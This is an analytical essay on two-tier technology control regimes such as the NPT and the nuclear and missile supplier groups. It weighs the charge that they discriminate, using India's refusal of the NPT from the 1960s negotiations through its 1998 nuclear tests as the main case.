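# Two-tier technology control regimes and charges of discrimination

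## What a two-tier control regime is, and what "discrimination" means in one

A two-tier control regime is a treaty, supplier group or export rule that gives one class of states rights or access it denies to another. The best known is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Five of its parties may keep nuclear weapons, and all the others promise never to have any. Exporting states have also formed informal supplier groups, in which they agree on what sensitive nuclear, missile, chemical or military goods to sell and on what terms. Governments defend these arrangements by arguing that some technologies are so dangerous that the fewer states hold them, the safer everyone is. The United States has for some years defended its limits on selling advanced chips to China in much the same terms, and the argument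 now extends to the most capable AI models.

States on the lower tier have objected from the start. India, Brazil, Egypt and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states outside the Cold War blocs, have called the rules discriminatory. Some critics speak of "nuclear apartheid" or "technological apartheid", meaning a permanent division between states that may have a technology and those that may not. But "discrimination" covers several different grievances, which take some knowledge of the rules to tell apart, and a government can hold one without the others.

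### The bargain in the NPT

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, creates the two classes in Article IX(3), which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no other state could ever qualify, and the criterion was in effect a fixed list of five states.

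The list is also very hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block the addition of a sixth.

A state's duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on its class. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The article does not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from building more for themselves. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

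Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them. Under the article's second paragraph, any party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards cover the material. The nuclear supplier groups grew out of that paragraph.

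In return the lower tier got two promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", the same word that critics use against the treaty. All parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But no party has to transfer any particular technology, as Brockmann, Bromley and Maletta point out in a 2024 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

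The other promise is disarmament. Under Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. The treaty did set deadlines for the lower tier's safeguards duties. Under Article III(4), the original non-nuclear-weapon parties had 180 days to open talks on a safeguards agreement, and eighteen months from the start of those talks to bring it into force.

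The negotiators knew that the deal was lopsided. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had set five principles for the treaty, one of which called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a study by a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, examines the finished text against those principles. It treats peaceful uses and security guarantees as parts of the balance and disarmament as a separate principle. On this reading, the non-nuclear states accepted unequal status and were owed something in return. The treaty's first term ran for 25 years, which gave them a date on which to ask for it. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the division into two classes no longer had an end date.

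### How a supplier group works

Supplier groups have no treaty of their own. Their commitments are political, and each member carries them out through its own law and decides its own export licences. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019) describes four main groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

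Members of each regime keep a control list, which names the goods that need a licence and sets technical thresholds for them. Every member must agree to change an entry, which often takes two to four years. Guidelines set out when to grant a licence and what assurances to demand from the buyer's government. When a member refuses a sale, it notifies the others, and in most regimes they promise not to approve the same sale to the same state without consulting the member that refused. Brockmann calls this a "no undercut" policy.

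Denial notices matter more to a buyer than the regimes' formal position suggests. The NSG and the MTCR both stress, correctly, that they make no licensing decisions as a group. But when one member turns a state down, the next seller it approaches will consult the first. The aim is partly commercial. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sharing refusals among MTCR members ensures that none of them profits from another's restraint.

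Admission also works by consensus. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces the NSG's procedure to a 1993 meeting in Lucerne. Under that procedure, all existing members must agree to invite a newcomer, so any one of them can keep a candidate out, and the newcomer must accept the guidelines in full.

The NSG began as a response to India's nuclear test of 1974. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), refers to an explosion by "a non-nuclear-weapon State", without naming India, which showed that buyers could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers met in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. France did not join the NPT until 1992. In 1978 the group published guidelines with a "trigger list" of nuclear items, so called because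 selling one triggers a demand for safeguards in the buyer's country. The group did very little between then and 1991.

The suppliers made larger changes in 1992. Evidence had emerged that an NPT party had run a secret weapons programme using dual-use goods that the list did not cover, so the members added a dual-use list and a system of refusal notices. They also tightened the conditions of sale. The NPT calls for safeguards on the material involved in a sale, but the suppliers now required a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on everything nuclear it had or would later acquire before it could buy anything on the trigger list. In 1994 they added that a supplier should refuse any sale it believes would contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer is an NPT party. The group now has 48 members.

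The MTCR dates from 1987 and has 35 members. Its main distinction is between two categories of items. Category I covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry a 500 kg payload 300 km or more, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems, and the plants that make them. Under the MTCR Guidelines, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" transfers of Category I items, whatever their purpose, and sell no Category I production plants. Members have more discretion over Category II, which covers less capable systems and a long list of components and materials.

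The Guidelines also state that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", so long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. But almost any satellite launcher could contribute, since its technology is, in the MTCR's own words, "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) confirms that the controls include no general exception for dual-use goods going to space programmes. A US memorandum, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* summarises, softens this by allowing case-by-case review of Category I launcher exports, but only for "select and vetted" partners.

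### The regimes in 2026

In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to Libby Flatoff and Daryl Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association. The conference's president said one very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. By November, members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal from the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the parties still divided over all three parts of the treaty's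 bargain, which are disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 one over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2022, the state that blocked agreement was one of the five. These failures are therefore not clear evidence that the division between the two classes is breaking up the treaty.

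The supplier groups have a different problem with their own leading members. In a June 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta report that Russia has been vetoing additions to the control lists of the three groups it belongs to. They describe the United States as a founding and, "until recently", leading member of all four groups. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut its contacts with foreign governments on export controls. The Trump administration has also used national export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, and China has responded with wide controls on critical minerals.

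The groups still function. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records small updates to the control lists during 2025 and no serious attempt to dismantle the system. But Bromley and Maletta fear for the groups' legitimacy, with reason. The lists apply to all destinations and rest on shared security aims, so when a leading member trades its controls away for tariff concessions, it becomes harder to answer the old suspicion that security is a cover for commerce.

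### Four complaints under one word

At least four distinct grievances travel under the name of discrimination.

- Unequal legal status: China, which tested in 1964, holds its weapons lawfully under the NPT, while India, which tested in 1974, could join only by giving its weapons up.
- Unequal burdens of inspection: Brazil must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and the treaty puts no such duty on the United States.
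- Unequal access to civilian technology: a space agency that wants to buy a large rocket stage to launch weather satellites meets the same presumption of refusal as an army that wants a missile.
- No voice in making the rules: a government outside the NSG that wants to buy a reactor must meet conditions that its diplomats had no part in writing.

Fixing one of these may not fix the others. If the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed, the space agency would still have trouble buying its rocket stage. Joining a supplier group gives a state a say in the group's decisions, and often easier trade, but does not change its status under the NPT. Bromley and Maletta name India and Mexico among the states that were sceptical at first because they feared losing access to advanced technology, but later sought and gained membership of one or more groups.

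Of the four complaints, the suppliers come nearest to conceding the one about voice. In the IAEA circular, the NSG's members write that they "understand the reasons" for concern about rules made without outsiders' participation. They have responded with openness, through seminars, a website and published guidelines, but outsiders still have no vote on the rules. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to run export controls, and the suppliers' lists are the standard model, so many governments now enforce lists they never negotiated.

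The complaint about access is the hardest to measure. The NSG's members maintain that they have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. They give no figures, and a count of refusals would miss orders that buyers never placed because they expected to be refused. Western governments cite studies in which states that adopt export controls also trade more in high technology. This is also weak evidence, because states with a large high-technology trade have the most reason to adopt controls. Brockmann, Bromley and Maletta judge that supply-side restrictions are one factor among many, and that sanctions often matter more than export controls. If they are right, the restrictions do cause harm, but less than critics claim, and some of the harm comes from sanctions instead.

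### The case for unequal rules

Defenders of two-tier rules argue that the alternative is worse, above all for the states on the lower tier, and rarely claim that the rules are equal. Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state chiefly gains its neighbours' promise not to build nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil are each safer if the other has no bomb, whatever the five recognised nuclear powers do. A rule that let every state build nuclear weapons would treat them all alike but leave nearly all of them in more danger. On this view, today's treaty should be compared with a world of thirty nuclear powers, because a world with none was never a realistic option.

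The same reasoning applies to inspections and exports. Safeguards exist to catch the diversion of material to weapons, and a state that may lawfully have weapons has nothing to divert. On exports, the MTCR argues that licences "are not bans", and that common guidelines give suppliers the confidence to sell, where a cautious government might otherwise sell nothing. NSG members add that they follow their own rules as buyers, since most of them import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as any outsider.

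It is also hard to call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty an imposition, because nearly all the states bound by it chose to join and may leave. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, according to the IAEA's tally. Another 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil and Argentina, while Egypt, then the United Arab Republic, voted in favour. About 190 states have since joined. The parties agreed in 1995 to keep the treaty indefinitely, and any of them may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

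This is a good argument, but it answers some of the complaints much better than others. The safety half supports having few holders, but it doesn't explain why they should be the five that happened to test before 1967, or why they should stay holders forever. It also depends on controls keeping the number down. Brockmann says export controls slow a determined state and raise its costs, but will not stop one with even a modest industrial base.

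A state's consent covers only what it signed. The NPT's parties signed a bargain that includes Articles IV and VI, so a party that believes the five nuclear-weapon states have defaulted on disarmament can complain without contradicting its own signature. India never signed. Nor did anyone outside the supplier groups consent to the suppliers' rules beforehand. The NSG can partly answer this objection, because the NPT parties endorsed its 1992 safeguards condition at their 1995 conference. The MTCR has no underlying treaty that states could have joined. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* still defends restricted membership, arguing that a group open to all would import every political quarrel in the world and stop working, and it calls the critics' talk of a suppliers' "cartel" unfair. That may well be right about efficiency, but it doesn't answer the complaint that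 outsiders have no say in the rules.

### What to ask of each case

The wording of a complaint reveals little about the motives behind it. Between 2021 and 2024 China put three resolutions to the UN General Assembly against "undue" restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes, and the votes in favour rose from 78 to 94 to 105. Many governments saw the resolutions as a Chinese campaign against US controls on advanced semiconductors. SIPRI's researchers think they also drew on older grievances among developing states, and these explanations can both be true. Brazil voted for the 2024 text as the outgoing chair of both the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and China has kept working inside the NSG throughout.

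Assessing a charge of discrimination therefore means answering four questions. What exactly did the treaty or the suppliers deny, and to whom? Which of the four complaints did the government make, in what words, and did it make the same one in private as in public? What other motives did it have, such as keeping a weapons programme open, protecting an industry or concern about a neighbouring rival? Did the state then stay out, join, comply under protest or build the technology itself?

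## India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the 1960s negotiations to the 1998 tests

India asked the UN General Assembly to put "non-proliferation of nuclear weapons" on its agenda on 10 October 1964, six days before China exploded its first atomic bomb. India abstained when the Assembly voted on the finished treaty in June 1968, and it has never signed. Indian governments have mostly explained the refusal by calling the treaty discriminatory. That explanation can be compared with what Indian officials told each other in secret government papers from 1968.

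### What India wanted in Geneva

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which included India and seven other non-aligned states, negotiated the treaty in Geneva. According to *NPT@50*, a brief by A. Vinod Kumar for the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, these eight states drew up the five principles that the General Assembly adopted in November 1965 as Resolution 2028. The treaty was to have no loopholes through which "nuclear or non-nuclear Powers" could proliferate. It was also to balance the two groups' obligations, lead towards disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave states free to set up regional nuclear-free zones.

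India built its case on the words "nuclear or non-nuclear". It argued that if a state with the bomb could proliferate, proliferation had to include making more bombs, which diplomats call vertical proliferation, as well as the spread of bombs to new countries. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that covered only the second. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts that forbade only non-nuclear states to make nuclear weapons.

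A month later, India's representative, V.C. Trivedi, went through the draft article by article. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) records his amendments. Every state, nuclear or not, would promise to make no more nuclear weapons. Inspections would also cover every state, and would go only as far as the nuclear powers would accept for themselves. The draft allowed the nuclear powers to help one another with weapons, and Trivedi's amendments would end this. A separate article would commit the nuclear powers to work for disarmament. Trivedi did not ask for a disarmament programme in the treaty itself, because he accepted that they would refuse one.

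These amendments would still have left two classes of state, since the five nuclear powers would have kept their existing bombs and no other state could have built any. In Trivedi's words, the treaty would "freeze that threat quantitatively". India was asking for equal duties from then on and would accept unequal arsenals for the time being. The request also suited India, because China had tested a hydrogen bomb that June but still had few weapons, and a halt to production would have kept its arsenal small. But India could hardly have counted on this, because China had already refused to sign any such treaty, as Trivedi told the committee.

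Other delegations took the demand for balance to mean that the non-nuclear states wanted compensation for giving up the bomb. Defenders of the NPT still often describe it as a bargain of that kind. Trivedi rejected the idea in June 1967, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967). He told the committee that nobody wanted compensation, and that a treaty that let some states go on making bombs would fail to stop proliferation. He also resented the suggestion that a country which opposed a discriminatory treaty must want nuclear weapons. He pointed out that China had exploded its hydrogen bomb ten days earlier and India had not changed its policy.

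The United States thought India was asking for full nuclear disarmament or nothing, which M.A. Husain, Trivedi's successor, denied in March 1968. He argued in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968) that a halt to production was not even a disarmament measure, because it would not destroy one existing weapon. He also repeated his criticism of the disarmament promise in Article VI, calling it "an imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it", which is still a fair description nearly sixty years later.

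### "Atomic apartheid" in 1967

The August 1967 draft also denied non-nuclear states nuclear explosives for peaceful use, which the superpowers' earlier drafts had not banned. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals, build dams and recover oil. The United States had warned the committee in 1966 that no state could develop a device for these purposes without also learning to make a bomb. In return for the ban, the nuclear powers offered to carry out peaceful explosions for non-nuclear states as a commercial service.

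Brazil and India led the few states that refused to accept this. Shaker quotes the Indian delegate, who compared India to Switzerland, which made no cars but would not want to sign away the right to make them. The delegate added that India would much rather import peaceful nuclear devices, as long as the decision was its own. In March 1967 the government had told the Parliament of India (1967) that the treaty should not be "discriminatory" or "unequal", and should not hold back nuclear science in developing countries, which needed it most.

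IDSA's brief records that India dismissed the offer of explosions for hire as "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly", and traces the phrases to the meetings of 23 May 1967 and 27 February 1968. The brief attributes both speeches to Husain, but he cannot have given the first, because the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament shows a speaker welcoming him as a newcomer on 23 January 1968. The speaker in May 1967 was almost certainly Trivedi, who represented India that summer and complained in September of a "super-commercial monopoly".

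In 1967 the phrase was about civilian technology. India objected that some countries would be able to use nuclear explosions to build canals, while the rest would have to hire those countries to do it. It insisted that it wanted no nuclear weapons.

This complaint about unequal access was accurate, but it was a weak case for changing the treaty because nobody could tell a peaceful device from a bomb. Shaker finds that the negotiators agreed unanimously that the two were indistinguishable. Brazil argued that a state with a peaceful explosive would still need several more steps to make a weapon, but that state's neighbours would have had to trust it not to take them. The economic loss also turned out to be small, and the United States gave up its own peaceful explosives programme in the 1970s without having used it to dig a canal.

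### The papers of April 1968

Husain put India's case to the General Assembly's First Committee on 14 May 1968, in a speech that an Indian journal reprinted as *Text of the Statement by Ambassador M.A. Husain of India* (2020). His government had already decided not to sign the treaty. On 11 April, Husain (1968) sent Prime Minister Indira Gandhi a top-secret note, *NPT and Security Assurances*, which took that decision as given and advised her on how to present it. Kumar's brief for IDSA dates the decision to well before the superpowers' joint draft of March. The note proves only that the decision had been made by April, and Husain acknowledged that the government might still change its mind.

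About a week later, a committee of senior officials turned his advice into instructions. P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, then rewrote them in a paper of 20 April, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968). The two officials handled India's four public objections to the treaty quite differently.

| Public objection | Husain's private view | Haksar's instruction |
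|---|---|---|
| The nuclear powers may go on making weapons | "Purely tactical", and not very convincing; keep it to justify not signing | Give it special emphasis |
| No firm link to disarmament | Justified, and an admitted weakness of the treaty | Vote for improvements, then explain that they fall short |
| Ban on peaceful explosives | India's "basic objection", but its distinction between the two kinds of explosion is "scientifically untenable" | Ask for orders if anyone proposes a separate treaty |
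| Inspections for one class only | Mention lightly, since pressing it would only embarrass the Soviet Union | Maintain that safeguards should apply to all |

The instruction on disarmament most strongly suggests that India would not have signed even a fairer treaty. Husain (1968), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers*, the record of the officials' meeting, proposed that if amendments to strengthen the treaty gathered support, India should vote for them and "safeguard our decision not to sign" by calling them inadequate. Haksar kept the plan and wrote of the coming amendments that "it is safe to predict that they will not" go far enough. Husain also advised against India proposing its own amendments, in case that implied a commitment to sign, though a government willing to sign a fairer treaty would have had good reason to propose them.

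Husain also wanted India to say little about China. If China looked like the main reason for refusing to sign, the nuclear powers could remove that reason by offering India more protection. Talk of a Chinese threat would also strengthen the demand inside India for a bomb, which was still against national policy. In 1967 Gandhi's previous secretary, L.K. Jha, had toured Moscow, Washington and London in search of a security guarantee. Husain thought the assurances on offer fell well short of a binding guarantee, but he advised against voting them down, in case China ever did attack. He did not want India to have to sign the treaty to get them. IDSA's brief infers from his advice that India was by then keen to avoid a guarantee, which probably goes too far.

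Kumar also concludes that India refused partly to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. The papers give this some support, though less than he suggests. Haksar conceded that this was part of the reason when he wrote that refusing was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open". He added that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone, but that having them was neither necessary nor desirable. There is better evidence of an interest in weapons in *India and the NPT*, where Weiss quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister. As early as 1948, Nehru said that India should develop atomic energy for peace, but that if the nation were compelled to use it otherwise, "no pious sentiments" would stop it.

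The charge of discrimination also appeared in advice to India's own leaders. Writing for the prime minister and her cabinet, Haksar began by insisting that India should judge the treaty by its own interests. He then compared it with the peace treaty with Japan, which India had also declined to sign because it was "unequal and discriminatory", and complained that the new treaty would add another division to a world already divided by ideology, alliances and wealth. He had no need to write propaganda for these readers, so he seems to have believed the charge, and to have seen no conflict between the principle and India's interests.

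### From the 1974 test to the test-ban treaty

India had not joined the NPT, so it was legally free to develop a peaceful nuclear explosive. Shaker reports that in 1972 the defence minister, Jagjivan Ram, told parliament that India's atomic scientists were studying how to carry out underground explosions. On 18 May 1974 they set off what the government called a peaceful nuclear explosion at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

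Few foreign governments believed India's claim that its 1974 test was a peaceful explosion, and Indians later dropped the claim themselves. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific team, told an interviewer in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. A year later Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, described the 1998 tests as an update of the capability India had shown in 1974. These statements seriously weaken the argument India made in its 1967 speeches. Trivedi may well have meant what he said about canals and dams, but the superpowers had correctly warned that the right he was defending was in practice a right to build a bomb.

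India then went 24 years without another test, which few people had expected. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that this inaction was awkward for the regime's defenders, who assumed that any state able to build nuclear weapons would do so. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented the UN with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in stages. Pranab Mukherjee, who later became foreign minister and whom Aiyar quotes, recalled Gandhi's promise that India would not "graduate" from the threshold of nuclear status. By most accounts, Gandhi secretly ordered work on deliverable weapons in 1989.

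Two decisions in the 1990s made this half-way position harder to keep. After the NPT was extended indefinitely in 1995, India could no longer hope to negotiate a different treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. India had called for an end to testing in 1954 and took part in the negotiations, but late in the talks the negotiators added a clause under which the treaty comes into force only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it.

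The 44 were the states with nuclear reactors that had taken part in the talks, so the clause did not single India out. Indian officials still saw it as coercion, because other countries would be waiting for India to sign. India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. It is still not in force.

### Jaswant Singh's case for the 1998 tests

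India carried out three underground nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government, a coalition led by his Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had been in office for less than two months. That autumn, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, defended the decision to test.

1. Nuclear weapons bring security and power, as the five recognised nuclear powers show by refusing to give theirs up.
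2. All nations' security interests are equal and legitimate.
3. So the world must either abolish nuclear weapons or accept that India may have them too.
4. Abolition is no longer in prospect, because the 1995 extension made the five arsenals legitimate for good.
5. India needs a deterrent of its own, because it lies between China and Pakistan, which work together on nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power protects it.
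6. The test-ban treaty was closing off India's options, so it had to act.

In his fifth premise, Singh used "nuclear apartheid" to mean "differentiated standards of national security". He pictured a zone of nuclear protection that ran "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", where four nuclear powers sheltered their partners. He added the rest of the Americas, along with Japan, South Korea and Australasia, which he placed under American protection, and China, which had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia were left outside.

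Singh's division differs from the one in the NPT. Japan and Germany are non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, with all the duties of the lower tier, yet Singh places them in the privileged group. His complaint is also very different from Trivedi's. In 1967 India objected that it might have to hire another country's nuclear explosives to dig a canal. By 1998 it was objecting that other countries had a nuclear deterrent, or an ally with one, and it did not.

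The first two premises are hard for a nuclear power to answer. The United States and Britain both insist that deterrence works for them, so neither can easily explain why it would fail in India. The usual reply is that each additional nuclear power makes nuclear war more likely, including for India. Singh did not address this argument, although he had an example in Pakistan, which, in his word, "predictably" tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May.

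The third premise also justifies more than Singh wanted. If every nation's security counts equally, Pakistan has the same claim to a deterrent as India, and so does any other state with a dangerous neighbour. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear-weapon state. Yet he described Chinese help to its weapons programme as a "flagrant violation" of the NPT, and so relied on the treaty he was attacking. He couldn't consistently object to Pakistan having the bomb, though he had a case against China for breaking its promises after it joined the treaty in 1992.

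Singh himself supplied the best evidence against his fourth premise. He praised the International Court of Justice for declaring unanimously, in July 1996, that states must pursue nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The declaration came more than a year after the treaty's extension, which had also prolonged the nuclear powers' duty to negotiate. That duty may have no practical force, as Husain complained in 1968, but a state legally bound to negotiate its weapons away doesn't hold a permanent licence for them. Singh argued more convincingly that, without a renewal date, the other parties had lost their best means of pressing for disarmament.

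Singh's map also has problems. Membership of the Organization of American States does not bring nuclear protection, and Latin America had chosen to become a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, borders both too, so Singh was wrong to claim that India was the only country "sandwiched between two nuclear weapons powers". But neither country had India's history of war with its neighbours, which is a much better argument than the map.

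Singh claimed that the test-ban treaty's clause naming India violated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. But the clause put no legal duty on India. It gave India the power to keep the treaty from coming into force, which India has used. Singh then wrote that India, having tested, already accepted the substance of the ban, and that only its signature was missing. It is hard to see why terms India found intolerable in April would be acceptable to it by September, unless its real difficulty was that it hadn't yet finished testing.

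### China, scientists, votes and status

Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton on the day of the first tests, and the letter soon reached the *New York Times*. He cited a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962 and another neighbour that it had helped to get the bomb, which matched much of India's public explanation. The threat was real. China had won the 1962 war and tested a bomb two years later, and a Pakistani scientist had more or less confirmed his country's bomb in an interview in 1987. This threat explains very well why India wanted the option of a weapon, but it explains the timing of the tests less well. China had been a nuclear power for 34 years, and India could already have retaliated against Pakistan without announcing that it had nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired a new medium-range missile in April 1998, but the BJP's manifesto had already promised nuclear weapons.

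Domestic politics fits the timing of the 1998 tests better. In December 1995 the Congress government of P.V. Narasimha Rao prepared a test but called it off after American satellites spotted the work and Washington objected. Vajpayee's first government, in 1996, reportedly approved a test but fell after thirteen days. When he returned to office in March 1998, the scientists had already made preparations, and his weak coalition had much to gain from a popular success. Gaurav Kampani's *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (1998) gives considerable weight to the scientists who ran India's nuclear and missile programmes and had lobbied several prime ministers for tests, as well as to the worsening security outlook.

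Singh denied that the 1998 tests had anything to do with votes. He argued that one small explosion would have been enough for that purpose, whereas India tested a range of designs. That range shows that the scientists got the test series they wanted, but it is weak evidence of why Vajpayee allowed it.

George Perkovich argues in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) that security alone explains neither the 1974 test nor the 1998 tests. The armed forces had almost no part in the 1974 decision, and India did not follow the test by building an arsenal, as a state acting out of fear might have. Perkovich puts more weight on a small circle of scientists and prime ministers, and on a former colony's wish to be recognized as a major power. Shaker quotes a prediction, made before the NPT was signed, that peaceful explosions would give India much of the prestige of China's bomb at far less cost and with none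 of the blame. Singh also stresses status throughout his article, calling nuclear weapons a "currency" of power and asking why India should devalue its own.

The desire for status is also the motive hardest to separate from the charge of discrimination, since a government that wants to join the top rank will naturally resent the rule that keeps it out. One way to tell them apart is to look at the remedy the government seeks. Singh repeated India's support for abolition, but in the meantime he asked the world to recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, which would have left about 180 other countries without that status.

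Shampa Biswas argues in *"Nuclear Apartheid" as Political Position* (2001) that race does shape the nuclear order, for instance in the Western habit of treating bombs as safe in some hands and dangerous in others, and that this made the charge of "nuclear apartheid" persuasive. But she also argues that when the BJP made the charge, it presented India as one wronged people and so hid a hierarchy at home, where the party's own nationalism treated Indian Muslims as outsiders.

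Indian opponents of the tests rejected the idea of an anti-imperialist bomb. Praful Bidwai and Achin Vanaik, two veteran anti-nuclear writers, argued that India had condemned nuclear deterrence for decades and had now adopted it, joining the system it claimed to resist. In her essay *The End of Imagination* (1998), the novelist Arundhati Roy answered the claim that the tests had exposed Western hypocrisy by saying that nobody had needed a bomb to see it. Their objection is strong, because a protest against a privilege loses most of its force when the protester's remedy is to share in it.

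### How other governments responded

On 6 June 1998 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1172. The Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests, told both states to stop developing nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them, and urged them to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty without conditions. It also reminded them that neither could be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

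The Council's five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so the resolution looked to many Indians like proof of their complaint. But that complaint does not easily explain the other members' votes. Brazil, which had been India's closest ally on peaceful explosives in 1967, voted to condemn the tests and joined the NPT that September. Kenya, Gabon and Gambia also voted to condemn them, although Singh would soon argue that what he called nuclear apartheid disadvantaged Africa as well as India.

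The penalties were short-lived. The Glenn Amendment required the United States to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and Japan froze new loans. In July Congress exempted credits for farm exports, because American wheat growers stood to lose sales. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. President George W. Bush lifted nearly all that remained in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

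Meanwhile Singh held fourteen rounds of talks with Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, between June 1998 and September 2000. Talbott writes in *Engaging India* (2004) that the United States wanted India to sign the test-ban treaty, stop making material for bombs, limit its missiles and tighten its export controls. India signed neither the test-ban treaty nor the NPT. Talbott admits that Singh came closer to his goal than Talbott did to his own. India kept its weapons, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the group's main condition of sale.

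### How much work the grievance did

Many governments agreed with India about the NPT and joined it anyway, so resentment of the treaty's two classes of state was clearly not enough to keep a state out. Sweden told the CCD, the Geneva committee's successor, that the treaty was "discriminatory by nature", and in the same speech supported it "categorically". South Africa had built six bombs under white rule and then dismantled them. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government, whose leaders had fought apartheid, helped to broker the treaty's indefinite extension.

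In 1968 India had a second reason to refuse, and Haksar's paper shows how closely it was tied to the first. Two of the five nuclear powers, China and France, were not going to sign the treaty. This might not have been decisive, he wrote, "but for the fact" that one of them was China. The NPT's cut-off date permanently placed India's most dangerous neighbour in the upper tier and India in the lower one. Sweden faced the same legal inequality but had not recently lost a war to one of the states that gained from it. The grievance did influence India's decision in 1968, but mostly because China was in the upper tier. It also made refusal respectable, and after years of calling the treaty unequal, no Indian government could easily sign it.

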